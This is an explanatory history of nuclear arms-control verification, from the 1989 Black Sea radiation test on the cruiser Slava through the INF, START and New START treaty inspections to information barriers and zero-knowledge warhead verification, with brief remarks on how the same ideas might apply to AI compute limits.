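By the late 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union were arguing about sea-launched cruise missiles, whose nuclear and conventional versions often looked identical. The Soviet Union wanted limits on the nuclear ones and believed that inspectors could verify them. The United States, which had deployed more of these missiles, held that they were too small and too easy to hide for limits to be verified. *The Black Sea Experiment* (Fetter and von Hippel, 1990) explains that the US Navy also refused to confirm or deny which of its ships carried nuclear weapons, and did not want Soviet inspectors aboard.

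The Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American environmental group, tried to break the impasse. Its Thomas Cochran agreed with the Soviet physicist Evgeniy Velikhov to test detectors on a warship. A colleague of Velikhov's had claimed that detectors could find warheads from kilometres away. At one kilometre, the formula above gives 0.03 neutrons per square metre per second, before any loss in the air. Cochran's *The Black Sea Experiment* (2011) reports that Gorbachev ordered the military to provide a warhead over the strenuous objections of one of the country's leading weapon designers.

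On 5 July 1989 the scientists boarded the Soviet cruiser *Slava* off Yalta. The Soviet Navy had left only one missile, armed with a nuclear warhead, in the ship's sixteen launch tubes, and told the visitors which tube held it. The teams used seven types of detector. Three were portable gamma-ray instruments that measured energy less precisely than the main American detector and added little to its results. Results from the other four varied widely.

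| Detector | Position | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| American germanium gamma-ray detector | On the launch tube, 0.73 m from the warhead | Identified uranium-235 and plutonium-239 |
| Soviet neutron detectors on two helicopters | About 30 m and 76 m from the ship | Found a neutron source at the right tube, only just above the threshold at 76 m |
| Large Soviet gamma-ray detector | On a vessel passing alongside | Did not find the warhead |
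| Soviet gamma-ray "telescope" on a truck | On shore | Did not find the warhead |

The Americans had permission to record for ten minutes, and a KGB officer stood by to enforce the limit. They collected about 24 minutes of data by starting the detector during setup and calibration. *Gamma-Ray Measurements of a Soviet Cruise-Missile Warhead* (Fetter, Cochran and colleagues, 1990) reports 393 gamma rays per second on the loaded tube, 36 on the empty tube next to it and 11, almost all from natural background, on the deck about 30 metres away.

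Background radiation was hard to measure on the ship. Its steel contains traces of natural radioactive material, and the background varied by about a factor of two over 30 metres. An inspector looking only for a rise in the total count would have had to come within 2 to 5 metres of the warhead to detect it. A larger detector or a longer count would not have helped, since the inspector could not have known how much of the rise came from the ship. For this reason, the large gamma-ray detector on the passing vessel picked up the *Slava* itself but not the warhead.

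Measuring the energy of each gamma ray made the evidence much more convincing. Ordinary materials contain only minute amounts of uranium-235 and plutonium-239, so clear signals from these isotopes could hardly have come from the steel or from other radioactive cargo such as depleted-uranium ammunition. The team estimated that their detector could have identified both isotopes through the top of the tube from about 4 metres. It might have identified the plutonium from 12 metres in front of the tube, where the lid seemed to block less radiation.

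The neutron detectors on the helicopters worked at much greater distances because neutrons pass through steel more easily than most gamma rays do, and because the detectors were much larger, at 2.5 square metres. The Soviet team divided the ship into ten zones and looked for any zone that exceeded the expected variation in the background (Belyaev, Lebedev and colleagues, *The Black Sea Experiment*, 1990). In a measurement lasting about ten seconds at 30 metres, the zone containing the loaded tube gave 6.87 counts per second above background, well over the threshold of 2.49.

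At 76 metres, the same zone gave 2.92 counts per second above background, and luck may have helped it pass the threshold of 2.73. By the inverse-square law, the signal measured at 30 metres should have fallen to about 1.1. The two readings came from different helicopters, and a random variation of one or two counts per second would not be surprising. Belyaev and colleagues nevertheless describe the system as designed to find a single warhead at 100 to 150 metres, where the signal is at most a tenth of the background.

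The Soviet Navy had already used the system near American ships in 1978 and 1979, and Belyaev and colleagues list four ships on which they say it detected nuclear weapons. The US Navy did not disclose what its ships carried, so outsiders could not check these detections.

### What the gamma rays gave away

A precise gamma-ray measurement can also reveal secrets about the warhead. The *Slava* data contained signs of uranium-232, which forms in nuclear reactors, so the Soviet Union must have recycled reactor uranium into its weapons. The gamma rays also indicated that the uranium was highly enriched and had almost no heavy metal around it. Both findings surprised the American team, according to Fetter and von Hippel.

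The American team then tried to reconstruct the warhead's design from the data. Many designs, with 3 to 6 kilograms of plutonium and 3 to 10 centimetres of explosive, matched the data about equally well because a change in one part could offset a change in another. The team concluded that a few short measurements could not reveal sensitive details.

The Russian weapons laboratories disagreed. Cochran recounts that scientists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American warheads, started with a library of US designs and looked for the parameters that best fitted the data. He was told that they identified the Soviet warhead as a two-stage weapon of a type known as an "oralloy burner" (oralloy is highly enriched uranium). Cochran did not think this harmed Soviet security, but it shows that the American team's conclusion was too broad, because an experienced weapon designer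 could learn things from the data that an outside physicist could not.

Fetter and colleagues suggested building detectors that would record only a few narrow energy bands, enough to recognise plutonium or uranium-235. Later designers went further with information barriers, devices that show an inspector only "yes" or "no".

### When the detector finds nothing

A strong signal of plutonium or enriched uranium right beside a launcher is good evidence that a nuclear warhead is inside. Finding nothing is harder to interpret. With the detector in the worked example, an unshielded plutonium warhead 10 metres away adds about 800 counts in a minute, so a normal background reading would almost certainly mean there was no such warhead. At 100 metres it adds about 8, too few to change the reading noticeably. Even at 10 metres, a normal reading would not rule out a shielded warhead or one made only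 of uranium.

The Black Sea test could not show how well detectors would find a warhead that someone was trying to hide, because this one sat above the deck in an unshielded launcher and the scientists knew where to look. They did not search a ship whose contents they did not know, which would have shown how often their instruments gave false alarms or missed a warhead. The other missiles had been removed, so the scientists had only empty tubes for comparison and no conventionally armed missile. The physics gives good reason to expect that a conventional missile would have produced readings much like those from an empty tube, but the test did not demonstrate this.

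After comparing results, the American and Soviet scientists agreed that some warheads would be extremely difficult or impossible to detect in this way. These included shielded warheads, those close to a nuclear reactor, and those without plutonium-240 or uranium-232.

Hiding the *Slava*'s warhead would have been possible but difficult. The launch tube had about 12 centimetres of space above the missile, enough in principle for a layer of tungsten to block the gamma rays. Fetter and colleagues point out that an inspector could have found the tungsten by looking inside the tube or by testing whether gamma rays from another source passed through it. The crew also did not appear able to lift the missile out at sea without a crane from another ship.

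Inspectors can also probe a missile with X-rays or neutrons. An X-ray image can reveal a dense core, even in an all-uranium warhead, or the shielding around it. A neutron beam can make the core emit neutrons of its own, detectable from roughly 10 metres. According to *Detecting Nuclear Warheads*, these methods cost more, may endanger people nearby and can expose secret details. X-rays also require access to both sides of the missile, so a submarine crew would have to take it out of its tube. It is easier to distinguish between two known missiles, and inspectors later used neutron detectors to tell Soviet SS-25s from banned SS-20s.

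The test did not persuade the US military. In December 1989 General Colin Powell, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, rejected Cochran's suggestion that both navies store their shorter-range nuclear weapons ashore. One of his reasons was that nobody had yet found an effective way to verify such an arrangement. Less than two years later, Bush and Gorbachev included these weapons in the same unilateral pledges that covered the Lance warheads. Both navies took their shorter-range nuclear weapons off their surface ships, although the two sides had no agreed way to check each other's compliance.

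## The INF Treaty: banning a missile whatever its warhead

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 8 December 1987, a year and a half before the scientists boarded the *Slava*. It banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whether the warheads were nuclear or conventional. Once the deadline for destroying these missiles had passed, an inspector who found one could prove a violation without using a radiation detector to check its warhead.

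### What the treaty covered

The treaty grew out of a dispute over the SS-20, a mobile Soviet ballistic missile with three nuclear warheads and a range of about 5,000 kilometres. According to the U.S. State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)*, NATO decided in 1979 to seek negotiations while preparing to deploy 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 cruise missiles in Western Europe. (A cruise missile flies like a small pilotless aircraft, while a ballistic missile coasts along an arc after its engines burn out.) The Federation of American Scientists reports that the United States had deployed 309 of the cruise missiles by 1987. That July, Gorbachev agreed that both sides would eliminate their intermediate-range missiles worldwide.

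Despite its usual name, the treaty applies to any ground-launched ballistic or cruise missile in the range band that is a "weapon-delivery vehicle", whether or not the missile is nuclear. In May 1988, shortly before the treaty took effect, the two governments exchanged notes to settle what that term meant. They defined a weapon as "any warhead, mechanism or device" designed to damage or destroy a target, including weapons based on future technologies.

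The treaty also applied to whole types of missile. If a state had tested or deployed one missile to deliver weapons, every missile of that type counted as a weapon-delivery vehicle. If one launcher had held or fired a banned missile, every launcher of that type was treated as if it had. A state therefore could not argue that a type was capable but particular examples were not, as the United States might have done about its B-29s in 1948.

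Missiles launched from ships and aircraft remained legal at any range, and so did missiles belonging to other countries, such as Britain and France.

### Why conventional cruise missiles were not exempt

According to the State Department, the United States consulted its allies and then set five conditions for any agreement, including that it must not weaken NATO's conventional defences and that it must be effectively verifiable. Exempting conventional cruise missiles would have helped preserve those defences but made the agreement harder to verify. In its account, the department does not explain how officials weighed these two effects.

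If the treaty had exempted conventionalversions, each side could have kept its launchers, crews and production lines. Since nuclear and conventional versions could look alike, the other side would have had to check the warhead on every missile, and keep checking in case someone swapped it. The negotiators would have had to agree on how to do this, and the US Navy's resistance to inspections of its own cruise missiles suggests how hard that would have been.

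The exemption still had supporters. *Cruise Missile Ban Skews Ground Forces' Balance*, an opinion article published in the Los Angeles Times shortly before the signing, argued that NATO was giving up one of its best prospects for stopping a Soviet invasion without nuclear weapons. Under a plan known as "follow-on force attack", NATO would strike Soviet reinforcements far behind the front before they could join the battle. Soviet air defences had made bombing raids dangerous, and accurate Soviet missiles might destroy the bombers on their airfields. Ground-based cruise missile launchers, by contrast, could move and hide. Their long range also suited a defender, who has to spread forces along a whole front but could concentrate missile fire wherever the enemy attacked.

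According to the article, missiles on ships and aircraft were a poor substitute because the ships and airfields were themselves vulnerable. Submarines were safer, but NATO would have needed thousands of missiles and could not afford to put that many on submarines.

The loss was real, but only of an option to deploy conventional missiles. The article described a "potential contribution" from such missiles, while the American cruise missiles then in Europe were part of NATO's nuclear force. The article's preferred treaty would have banned ballistic missiles for perhaps ten years and left cruise missiles alone. That would have let the United States keep the cruise missiles it had just deployed, so it is hard to see why Moscow would have accepted.

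The article also argued that the Soviet Union could stockpile ground-launched cruise missiles by calling them sea-launched ones, which could easily be fired from land. This was a real weakness, since sea-launched missiles were legal. Exempting conventional ground-launched missiles would have made it worse by giving a cheater a second kind of permitted missile to hide the banned ones among.

### What inspectors could ignore

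The total ban made it unnecessary to find out which warhead a missile carried, or how quickly a crew could change it. The treaty also set temporary ceilings on warheads while both sides were destroying their missiles, but nobody had to inspect the warheads to apply them, because the treaty counted every missile as carrying the maximum number that the parties had listed for its type.

Inspectors also did not have to track the warheads after the missiles were destroyed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions* sets out how to destroy the front section of each missile "minus nuclear warhead device". The owner removed and kept the nuclear part, and inspectors watched the rest being destroyed. The two countries eliminated 2,692 missiles this way by May 1991, and neither was obliged to destroy any nuclear warheads.

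In *The GPT Dilemma*, Hickey (2024) uses the treaty as a model for military AI and concludes that limits on weapons platforms would be more workable than limits on AI models. A cap on the size of AI clusters, whatever they compute, would follow the same principle. The INF Treaty still required a great deal of observation, much of it because permitted missiles resembled banned ones.

### What they still had to check

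Each side declared the number, location and dimensions of its missiles and launchers, and updated the figures every six months. Inspectors could check declared sites at short notice, including ones that had closed. They could do this twenty times a year for the first three years, fifteen for the next five and ten for the last five. They could look into any building or container large enough to hold a banned item. At the factory that had made SS-20 launchers, they could recognise one by its six axles.

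The hardest missile to deal with was the SS-25, a Soviet intercontinental missile. The treaty allowed it because its range of 10,500 kilometres was nearly twice the upper limit, but its first stage looked like that of the SS-20, according to the White House's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message* (1988) to the Senate. The same plant, at Votkinsk near the Ural Mountains, had assembled both missiles.

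The treaty allowed up to thirty American inspectors to live at Votkinsk and watch the plant's gates. A Soviet team did the same at a former Pershing factory in Magna, Utah. Votkinsk had to declare any shipment large and heavy enough to contain an SS-20 or its longest stage. Inspectors could weigh and measure the shipment, and eight times a year they could look inside a missile canister. They could also image a canister through its walls. *Arms Control Treaty Verification* (DeVolpi, 1989) describes the system chosen for Votkinsk, an accelerator that sent high-energy radiation through selected parts of the canister to measure the diameter of the rocket motor. The SS-20 and SS-25 differed enough in diameter for inspectors to tell them apart without an image of the warhead.

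Inspectors could sometimes rule out a banned missile by looking at it with a torch. A former American inspector, writing in The Moscow Times (2015), describes a day in March 1990 when the US site commander asked the plant to "pop the lid" of a canister in a railcar. The inspectors shone their lights along the missile and counted three stages, so it was not an SS-20, which had two.

Satellites helped monitor SS-25 bases that inspectors could not visit. Up to six times a year, the United States could ask the Soviet Union to open the garage roofs at one of these bases. The crews then had six hours to bring the missiles out on their launchers, and had to leave them in the open until twelve hours after the request.

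### One warhead or three

The Soviet Union planned to convert some of its SS-20 bases for SS-25s, and American negotiators worried that a sealed SS-25 canister on its launcher might conceal an SS-20. They chose to distinguish the missiles by their number of warheads, since the SS-20 had three and the SS-25 had one. After considerable discussion, the Soviet Union agreed to let inspectors measure the neutrons coming through the canister.

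Inspectors first needed to know what each missile's radiation looked like. In the summer of 1989 an American team visited one base with SS-20s and another with SS-25s, and took benchmark measurements that its Soviet escorts confirmed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* describes the procedure that the two governments agreed that December:

1. The inspectors set up their detector outside a canister and measured the fast neutrons, while Soviet escorts watched and recorded the same data.
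2. Both teams compared the result with the benchmark.
3. If it differed by no more than 50 per cent, they accepted that the canister did not contain a banned missile.
4. If it differed by more, the Soviet side had to open the canister and let the inspectors look.
5. Whatever the readings, the inspectors could choose one canister at random and have it opened.

The 50 per cent margin still left a large gap between the readings for one warhead and three. Suppose that every warhead emitted neutrons at the same rate and that the benchmark for an SS-25 was 100 counts. Any reading from 50 to 150 would pass. An SS-20, with three warheads, would give about 300, so anyone trying to pass it off as an SS-25 would have to block half its neutrons. The real warheads differed, as did their arrangement in the missiles, so the benchmark measurements were more useful than a calculation like this one.

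The inspectors stood next to the canister and had to decide only whether it matched a missile they had already measured. A false alarm did little harm because it led to an opened canister rather than an accusation, and the inspectors could then see which missile was inside.

Inspectors could still have missed a violation, because an SS-20 with two of its three warheads removed might have given an acceptable reading. The random opening gave some protection. Soviet declarations listed nine launchers at many SS-20 bases. If a converted base held nine missiles and one was a disguised SS-20, opening one at random would have had a one-in-nine chance of finding it. With three disguised, the chance would have been one in three. Inspectors could also come back, and hiding enough missiles to matter would have been riskier than hiding one.

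This test used the payload to identify the missile. Both missiles were nuclear, so it did not separate nuclear from conventional warheads. *Radiation detection in treaty verification*, a paper from Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, notes that the test was the treaty's only verification provision that dealt with nuclear components. It revealed little about them. DeVolpi expected inspectors to measure only the total radiation, without forming an image that might show a warhead's design.

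### The 9M729 and the limits of a ban by range

The treaty had no expiry date, but its inspections ended on schedule in 2001, thirteen years after it took effect. From then on, each side had to rely mainly on its own intelligence. The treaty eventually collapsed in a dispute over a Russian cruise missile, the 9M729, which NATO calls the SSC-8.

American officials first raised the missile with Congress in 2011, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, and with Russia in 2013, once it was clear that the missile was ground-launched. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* records that the State Department found Russia in violation in every annual report from 2014 to 2018. Russia later deployed several battalions of the missile.

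Russia denied that the missile broke the treaty. In January 2019 its defence ministry displayed a launch canister for the 9M729 and gave the missile's maximum range as 480 kilometres, just under the limit. The dispute was about range, and neither government had to prove what warhead the missile carried, since a conventional 9M729 with a range of 500 kilometres or more would have been as illegal as a nuclear one.

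A missile's range is hard to judge from outside. The treaty defined the range of a new ballistic missile as the greatest distance its owner had tested it to, and the range of a new cruise missile as the distance it could fly in its standard design before running out of fuel. A cruise missile can fly 400 kilometres in a test and land with fuel left, so a test may not show its full range. Displaying the missile's canister does not show the size of its fuel tank either.

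Dan Coats, then the US director of national intelligence, said in November 2018 that Russia had tested the missile from a fixed launcher to well over 500 kilometres, and then from a mobile launcher to less than 500. The treaty allowed states to use fixed launchers on land to test missiles meant for ships or aircraft, and mobile ground launchers for shorter-range missiles. Each set of tests could therefore have looked legal by itself. If Coats was right that both involved the same missile, Russia had broken the treaty. But neither government published enough flight data for outsiders to work out the missile's range.

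Podvig argues that the two countries could have resolved the dispute if the treaty had included a way to verify a cruise missile's range. Verification might at least have settled the facts, but it is less certain that it would have saved the treaty, because Russian leaders had other reasons for wanting to leave. Russia Matters traces their dissatisfaction to the period after the United States withdrew in 2002 from a treaty limiting missile defences. In 2007 President Vladimir Putin said that the INF Treaty no longer served Russia's interests, according to The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*.

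Russia also accused the United States of violations, including one involving Aegis Ashore, the American missile-defence sites in Europe. Acton, MacDonald and Vaddi (2021), in *Reimagining Nuclear Arms Control*, explain that the sites' launchers are adapted from the Mk-41, which US warships use to fire both interceptors and cruise missiles. Moscow feared that the land-based launchers could also fire cruise missiles, which the United States denied. Banning missiles by range had removed the need to look for nuclear warheads, but an outsider still could not see what was inside an Aegis Ashore launcher. Acton and colleagues suggest looking for visible features that would rule out offensive use and, if there are none, letting Russian inspectors look inside a sample of the launchers.

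The two governments did not agree on any such arrangement. The United States gave the required six months' notice and left the INF Treaty (described in NTI's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet*), which ended on 2 August 2019. Both countries were then free to build ground-launched intermediate-range missiles again, with nuclear or conventional warheads.

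## START and New START: counting rules, visible differences and inspections

The INF Treaty did not need to count warheads because it abolished the missiles that carried them. Both countries meant to keep thousands of long-range, or "strategic", weapons, so the treaties on those weapons had to limit warheads. START, signed in July 1991, and New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the warheads on intercontinental missiles, submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers. Negotiators therefore needed rules for counting the warheads on each missile or bomber, and a way to show that some bombers carried none.

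### Counting rules

A counting rule assigns each platform an agreed number of warheads, regardless of how many it carries. START gave every type of ballistic missile a fixed number. An American Trident II submarine missile counted as eight warheads even if the Navy had put only four on it. An observer who could identify the types and count the missiles could work out the total.

The counting rules were more generous for bombers. Under START, a bomber without long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as one warhead, however many bombs it could carry. Each of the first 150 American bombers with such missiles counted as ten. New START counted every nuclear bomber as one warhead.

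| Platform and load | Weapons carried | START's count | New START's count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B-52H with a full load of cruise missiles | 20 | 10 | 1 |
| Trident II with four warheads | 4 | 8 | 4 |

New START counted each heavy bomber as one warhead, so forty fully loaded B-52Hs would carry 800 cruise missiles but count as only 40 of the 1,550 warheads allowed. American negotiators had long wanted rules that favoured bombers, because bombers take hours to reach their targets and so are poorly suited to a surprise attack. By 2011 neither the United States nor Russia routinely kept nuclear weapons on its bombers, so an exact count of the weapons on board would usually have been zero.

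START also had to deal with a state that might test a large missile with a single warhead and add more later. The treaty text, in the copy that the human rights group Equipo Nizkor hosts, sets a minimum count for certain new types of missile, including those with only one warhead. The calculation starts from the missile's throw-weight, roughly the weight it can send towards a target:

minimum count = 40% of throw-weight ÷ weight of the lightest warhead tested on that type, rounded down

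A missile with a throw-weight of 2,000 kilograms and a lightest warhead of 150 kilograms would count as carrying at least five warheads, since 40 percent of the throw-weight is 800 kilograms and 800 ÷ 150 is 5.3. The count was based on what the missile could carry, so nobody had to find out how many warheads were on it.

New START dropped START's fixed warhead number for each type of missile. Its limit of 1,550 covered "the actual number of warheads" on deployed missiles, plus one per bomber, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty*. START's inspectors had checked only that a missile carried no more warheads than the number assigned to its type, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*. New START's inspectors had to confirm the actual number on each missile they inspected, which was more accurate but required much better access.

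### Making bombers look different

A counting rule that treats two versions of the same bomber differently works only if observers can tell them apart. SALT II, a 1979 strategic arms treaty that never entered into force, used "functionally related observable differences", visible features that indicate whether an aircraft can do a particular job. The US Air Force added a curved fairing, or "strakelet", where each wing met the fuselage on B-52Gs that carried cruise missiles, so that Soviet satellites could distinguish them from other B-52Gs.

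START extended the idea by requiring five categories of bomber to be distinguishable from one another. *Paint the B-52s Brightly* (Parthemore and Dill, 2024) lists them: bombers with long-range nuclear cruise missiles, those with other nuclear weapons, those with only conventional weapons, training bombers and former bombers. A B-52G without strakelets belonged in the second category.

A strakelet only labels an aircraft, and a dishonest owner could presumably remove it. Physical features that stop an aircraft from carrying a weapon are better evidence. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Unclassified Attachments to U.S. Opening Plenary Statement for JCIC-XXVI* (2004), presented to the commission that handled disputes under START, describes several on the B-1B. The weapons bays were too small for a long-range nuclear cruise missile because a bulkhead between two of them was still in its original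 place. Covers sealed most of the joints under the fuselage where external missile pylons would attach.

The covers caused a dispute. START's documents required "a process equivalent to welding" but did not define it, and the Air Force had replaced some covers. In its statement, the United States explained that technicians bonded each cover to the aircraft with metal epoxy, added rivets or bolts, and painted over it. To settle the matter, the United States offered to let inspectors examine every B-1 at its bases without counting the visits against their annual quota.

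By then the B-1B had been a conventional bomber for ten years, and the United States told the other parties that it had no plans to change this. START nevertheless still classed it as a nuclear bomber. Removing it from the count under New START took further work. Pawlyk (2017), in *START Lanced the B-1's Nukes*, describes three steps:

1. Technicians altered the external attachment points so that nuclear pylons would no longer fit.
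2. They cut and removed the wiring in the weapons bays that could arm nuclear weapons.
3. They destroyed the pylons.

The Air Force converted the last B-1B in 2011. Each year after that, ten Russian officials visited one of the two B-1B bases, alternating between South Dakota and Texas, to confirm that nobody had reversed the work. They had to inspect the aircraft in person because satellite images could not show the missing wires.

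The conversion showed that a B-1B could not carry nuclear weapons at the time of the visit, but it did not rule out refitting the aircraft later. An Air Force arms control analyst told Pawlyk that "anything is possible with money and time", and an outside analyst thought the refit would be fairly cheap. But the United States had said in 2004 that any work to restore the cruise missile joints would take place at a major repair facility, where other countries would have had some chance of noticing it.

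Some of these differences are becoming less clear. Boeing's *New B-1 carriage design opens the door to more missions* (2026) describes a pylon that attaches to six of the points originally meant for nuclear cruise missiles. The Air Force wants it for new payloads on a bomber that no longer has a nuclear role, but in satellite images a B-1B with these pylons will look more like a cruise missile carrier than one with sealed joints did.

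The Air Force also converted some of its B-52Hs. The general in charge said the change would include an externally visible box, so that "you'll be able to tell which ones are modified", Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. Air Force Reserve Command put the total at 30 operational aircraft and 12 out of service. Russia's foreign ministry complained in 2018 that it could not confirm that the converted B-52Hs, and some converted submarine launch tubes, were unable to carry nuclear weapons. The box marked the aircraft that the United States said it had converted, but it did not settle whether the conversion worked.

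### Sea-launched cruise missiles: numbers without inspectors

From the mid-1980s the US Navy deployed nuclear Tomahawk cruise missiles, with a range of 2,500 kilometres, on surface ships and attack submarines. It also had conventional Tomahawks. The US–Soviet arms treaties did not limit the nuclear missiles, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear-Armed Sea-Launched Cruise Missile (SLCM-N)* (2025).

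In December 1987 Ronald Reagan and Gorbachev agreed to set ceilings on nuclear-armed sea-launched cruise missiles and look for a way to verify them, which could include on-site inspection. The test on the *Slava* gave some support to the Soviet view that inspectors with radiation detectors could verify the ceilings. American officials replied that finding a warhead in a known launch tube was easier than finding hidden missiles. A Tomahawk was small enough to fit in a torpedo tube, so a country could hide extra missiles in almost any warehouse and load them later.

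The American argument was strong against a limit on the total number of missiles a country owned, but weaker against a limit on missiles at sea, because inspectors could have checked ships in port. Those inspections would have put Soviet officers aboard American submarines, which the US Navy did not want.

Alongside START, the two governments settled for declaring every year how many nuclear sea-launched cruise missiles with ranges above 600 kilometres they planned to deploy in each of the next five years. Each promised not to declare more than 880. These were political commitments, not legally binding ones, and inspectors had no right to check the figures. The ceiling was also higher than the 758 nuclear Tomahawks that the US Navy had planned to buy.

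Such a declaration gives the other side a figure to compare with its own intelligence, and a government that lies risks embarrassment if a spy or defector exposes the lie. However, satellites could collect very little evidence about sea-launched missiles, so the comparison would have been weak. Bush's announcement in September 1991 soon made the ceiling irrelevant. The Navy had taken its nuclear Tomahawks off its vessels by mid-1992 and finished retiring them in 2013.

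The problem is due to return because Congress has ordered the Pentagon to have a new nuclear sea-launched cruise missile in service by 30 September 2034, and the 1991 declarations lapsed with START in 2009.

### How a New START inspection worked

New START allowed each side eighteen inspections a year. Ten were "Type One" visits to bases with deployed missiles or bombers, and eight were "Type Two" visits to places such as storage sites and test ranges. Each missile and bomber had a permanent identification number, which inspectors could read and compare with the owner's declarations.

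On a deployed missile, the treaty counted reentry vehicles, the cone-shaped shells that carry warheads down through the atmosphere. Each one counted as a warhead, even if it was conventional, so an inspector did not have to find out what was inside it. For a missile in a silo, the treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities* and the rules that went with it produced roughly this sequence:

1. The inspectors landed at an agreed airport and had up to four hours to name the base they wanted to visit.
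2. Within an hour, the hosts had to freeze activity at that base. They could not move missiles out, open silo doors or start adding or removing reentry vehicles.
3. At the base, the hosts declared how many reentry vehicles each missile carried. The inspectors then chose one missile.
4. At the silo, the hosts took a satellite-navigation reading, which had to match the declared position to within 12 seconds of latitude and longitude (about 370 metres in latitude).
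5. The inspectors watched the silo door open, normally from within 50 metres, and kept the silo in view while the hosts removed the front section, the part of the missile that holds the reentry vehicles.
6. The hosts could prepare the front section in a closed room. The inspectors first checked that the room contained no other reentry vehicles, and then watched or sealed the exits.
7. The hosts put a separate cover over each reentry vehicle. The inspectors could examine the covers beforehand, and measure rigid ones.
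8. Each inspector had up to 15 minutes to look at the front section from no more than five metres away and count the covered shapes.
9. Afterwards the inspectors searched the room again, in case the hosts had removed a reentry vehicle and left it there.

The covers hid the shape of the reentry vehicles but not their number. Most of the other steps were meant to ensure that the inspectors saw the right missile and that its load did not change before the count.

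Inspectors could check only a small sample. If a country had put extra warheads on 10 of its 100 missiles, one inspection would have a 10 per cent chance of picking one of those ten. Ten inspections, each choosing at random from all 100, would have a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.9^10). A planner considering such a violation would have had to expect to be caught within a year or two.

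Opponents of New START thought it gave up too much of START's verification. START had twelve types of inspection and exhibition, including visits to suspect sites, and the Heritage Foundation's *New START* argued that only two of START's verification provisions had survived relatively intact. Supporters replied that the inspections had become more efficient. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation quotes Admiral Mike Mullen, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, as saying there were almost twice as many inspections per facility as before.

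Mullen's claim depends on how one counts the inspections. START allowed 28 a year for 70 sites, or 0.4 per site, and New START allowed 18 a year for 35 Russian sites, or about 0.5. New START's rate reaches 0.8, double START's, only if each of the ten Type One inspections counts as two because it collected what had previously taken two inspections. Counting them this way is reasonable for deployed missiles, but it does not address the complaint that New START gave the United States less information about the production of new missiles.

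### Showing that an object is not nuclear

A front section may also hold objects that are not reentry vehicles, and a bomber may carry conventional weapons. If the hosts declared such an object non-nuclear, the inspectors could ask for proof. The hosts could then choose to measure the neutrons it emitted.

They first measured the background at least 50 metres away from the missile or bomber, twice, and took the average. They used this to calculate a threshold:

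threshold = background + 4 × √background

Next they placed the detector between 7 centimetres and 2 metres from the object, facing a point the inspectors had picked, and again averaged two readings. If the result was no higher than the threshold, the object was officially non-nuclear. With a background of 100 counts, the threshold was 140.

The multiplier of four allows for random variation in the counts. An object that emits no neutrons of its own would exceed the threshold only about once in 30,000 tests. A plutonium warhead would exceed it by a wide margin. A detector with the minimum sensitivity that the annex required of Russian equipment would record about 10 background counts in 100 seconds, which gives a threshold of 23. The model plutonium warhead that Fetter and colleagues described would add more than 6,000 counts in the same time from one metre away.

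Each side worried that the other might tamper with the detector, since a host who owned it could make it miss neutrons and an inspector who owned it could hide a recording device inside. The annex required the side that supplied the equipment to give the other a sample to examine. The detectors then stayed in sealed containers at the airport, and inspectors checked that each one still worked before using it. Sandia's newer detectors went through their first inspection in Russia shortly before February 2018, according to *New radiation detectors developed at Sandia used for New START inspections* (2018).

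The test could still miss a warhead made with uranium instead of plutonium. The annex made shielding harder by banning containers while objects removed from bombers were being measured. Inspectors could also see the object's rough size and where it sat on the missile or aircraft.

### Why a real warhead is harder to confirm

Suppose a treaty required a country to dismantle 1,000 warheads. Inspectors would have to confirm that each object arriving at the dismantling plant was a real warhead, since the country might send fakes and keep the weapons. A neutron reading well above the threshold would not prove that an object was a warhead, because a lump of plutonium also emits neutrons, as does the small radioactive source that New START inspectors carried to test their detectors.

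To rule out a fake, inspectors would have to measure features unique to a real warhead, such as the amount and arrangement of its plutonium, which are what its owner most wants to hide. Livermore's weapon designers had already learned more from the *Slava* gamma-ray readings than the American scientists on board expected. A test for absence avoids this problem because an object that is not a warhead has no warhead design to reveal. One reading close to background is enough to show that the object doesn't contain much plutonium.

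New START never required anyone to confirm that a warhead was real. A country that put an empty reentry vehicle on a missile would only have used up part of its own allowance. Once a treaty gives credit for destroying warheads, countries have an incentive to pass off fakes as real ones.

### Information barriers

In an information barrier, a detector inside a closed box records the warhead's radiation, and a computer compares the data with agreed criteria. The inspector sees only a green or red light, which shows whether the data meet the criteria.

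American scientists demonstrated such a system to Russian visitors at Los Alamos in August 2000, using a real plutonium component from a weapon. It tested six attributes, including whether the plutonium was weapon-grade and whether its mass exceeded a set threshold. The demonstration showed that the method could work on a classified object. But a plain lump of the right plutonium might also pass many such tests, so passing them was better evidence of weapon material than of a working weapon.

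The box is also hard to trust. If the host built it, a hidden switch might turn the light green for a fake. If the inspectors built it, it might store the warhead's secrets for them to recover later. The inspectors cannot take the box home afterwards to examine it, because it has held secret data. A partial solution is to build several identical boxes and let the inspectors choose one at random to use and another to take apart.

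Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, proposed using very old hardware and built a prototype around the 6502, a 1975 processor used in the Apple II home computer. The chip has only a few thousand transistors, so experts can check it under a microscope. Its makers also had no reason to add a secret feature that would defeat a warhead inspection decades later. A hidden flaw in the chip is therefore much less likely, though both sides would still have to check the detector, the wiring and the software.

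### Comparing warheads without learning their design

In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014) looked for a measurement that would never record the secret. They borrowed the idea of a zero-knowledge proof, a computer science method for convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here, the statement is that a warhead awaiting dismantlement matches a reference warhead that both sides accept as real. Some researchers also propose zero-knowledge proofs for checking AI computation.

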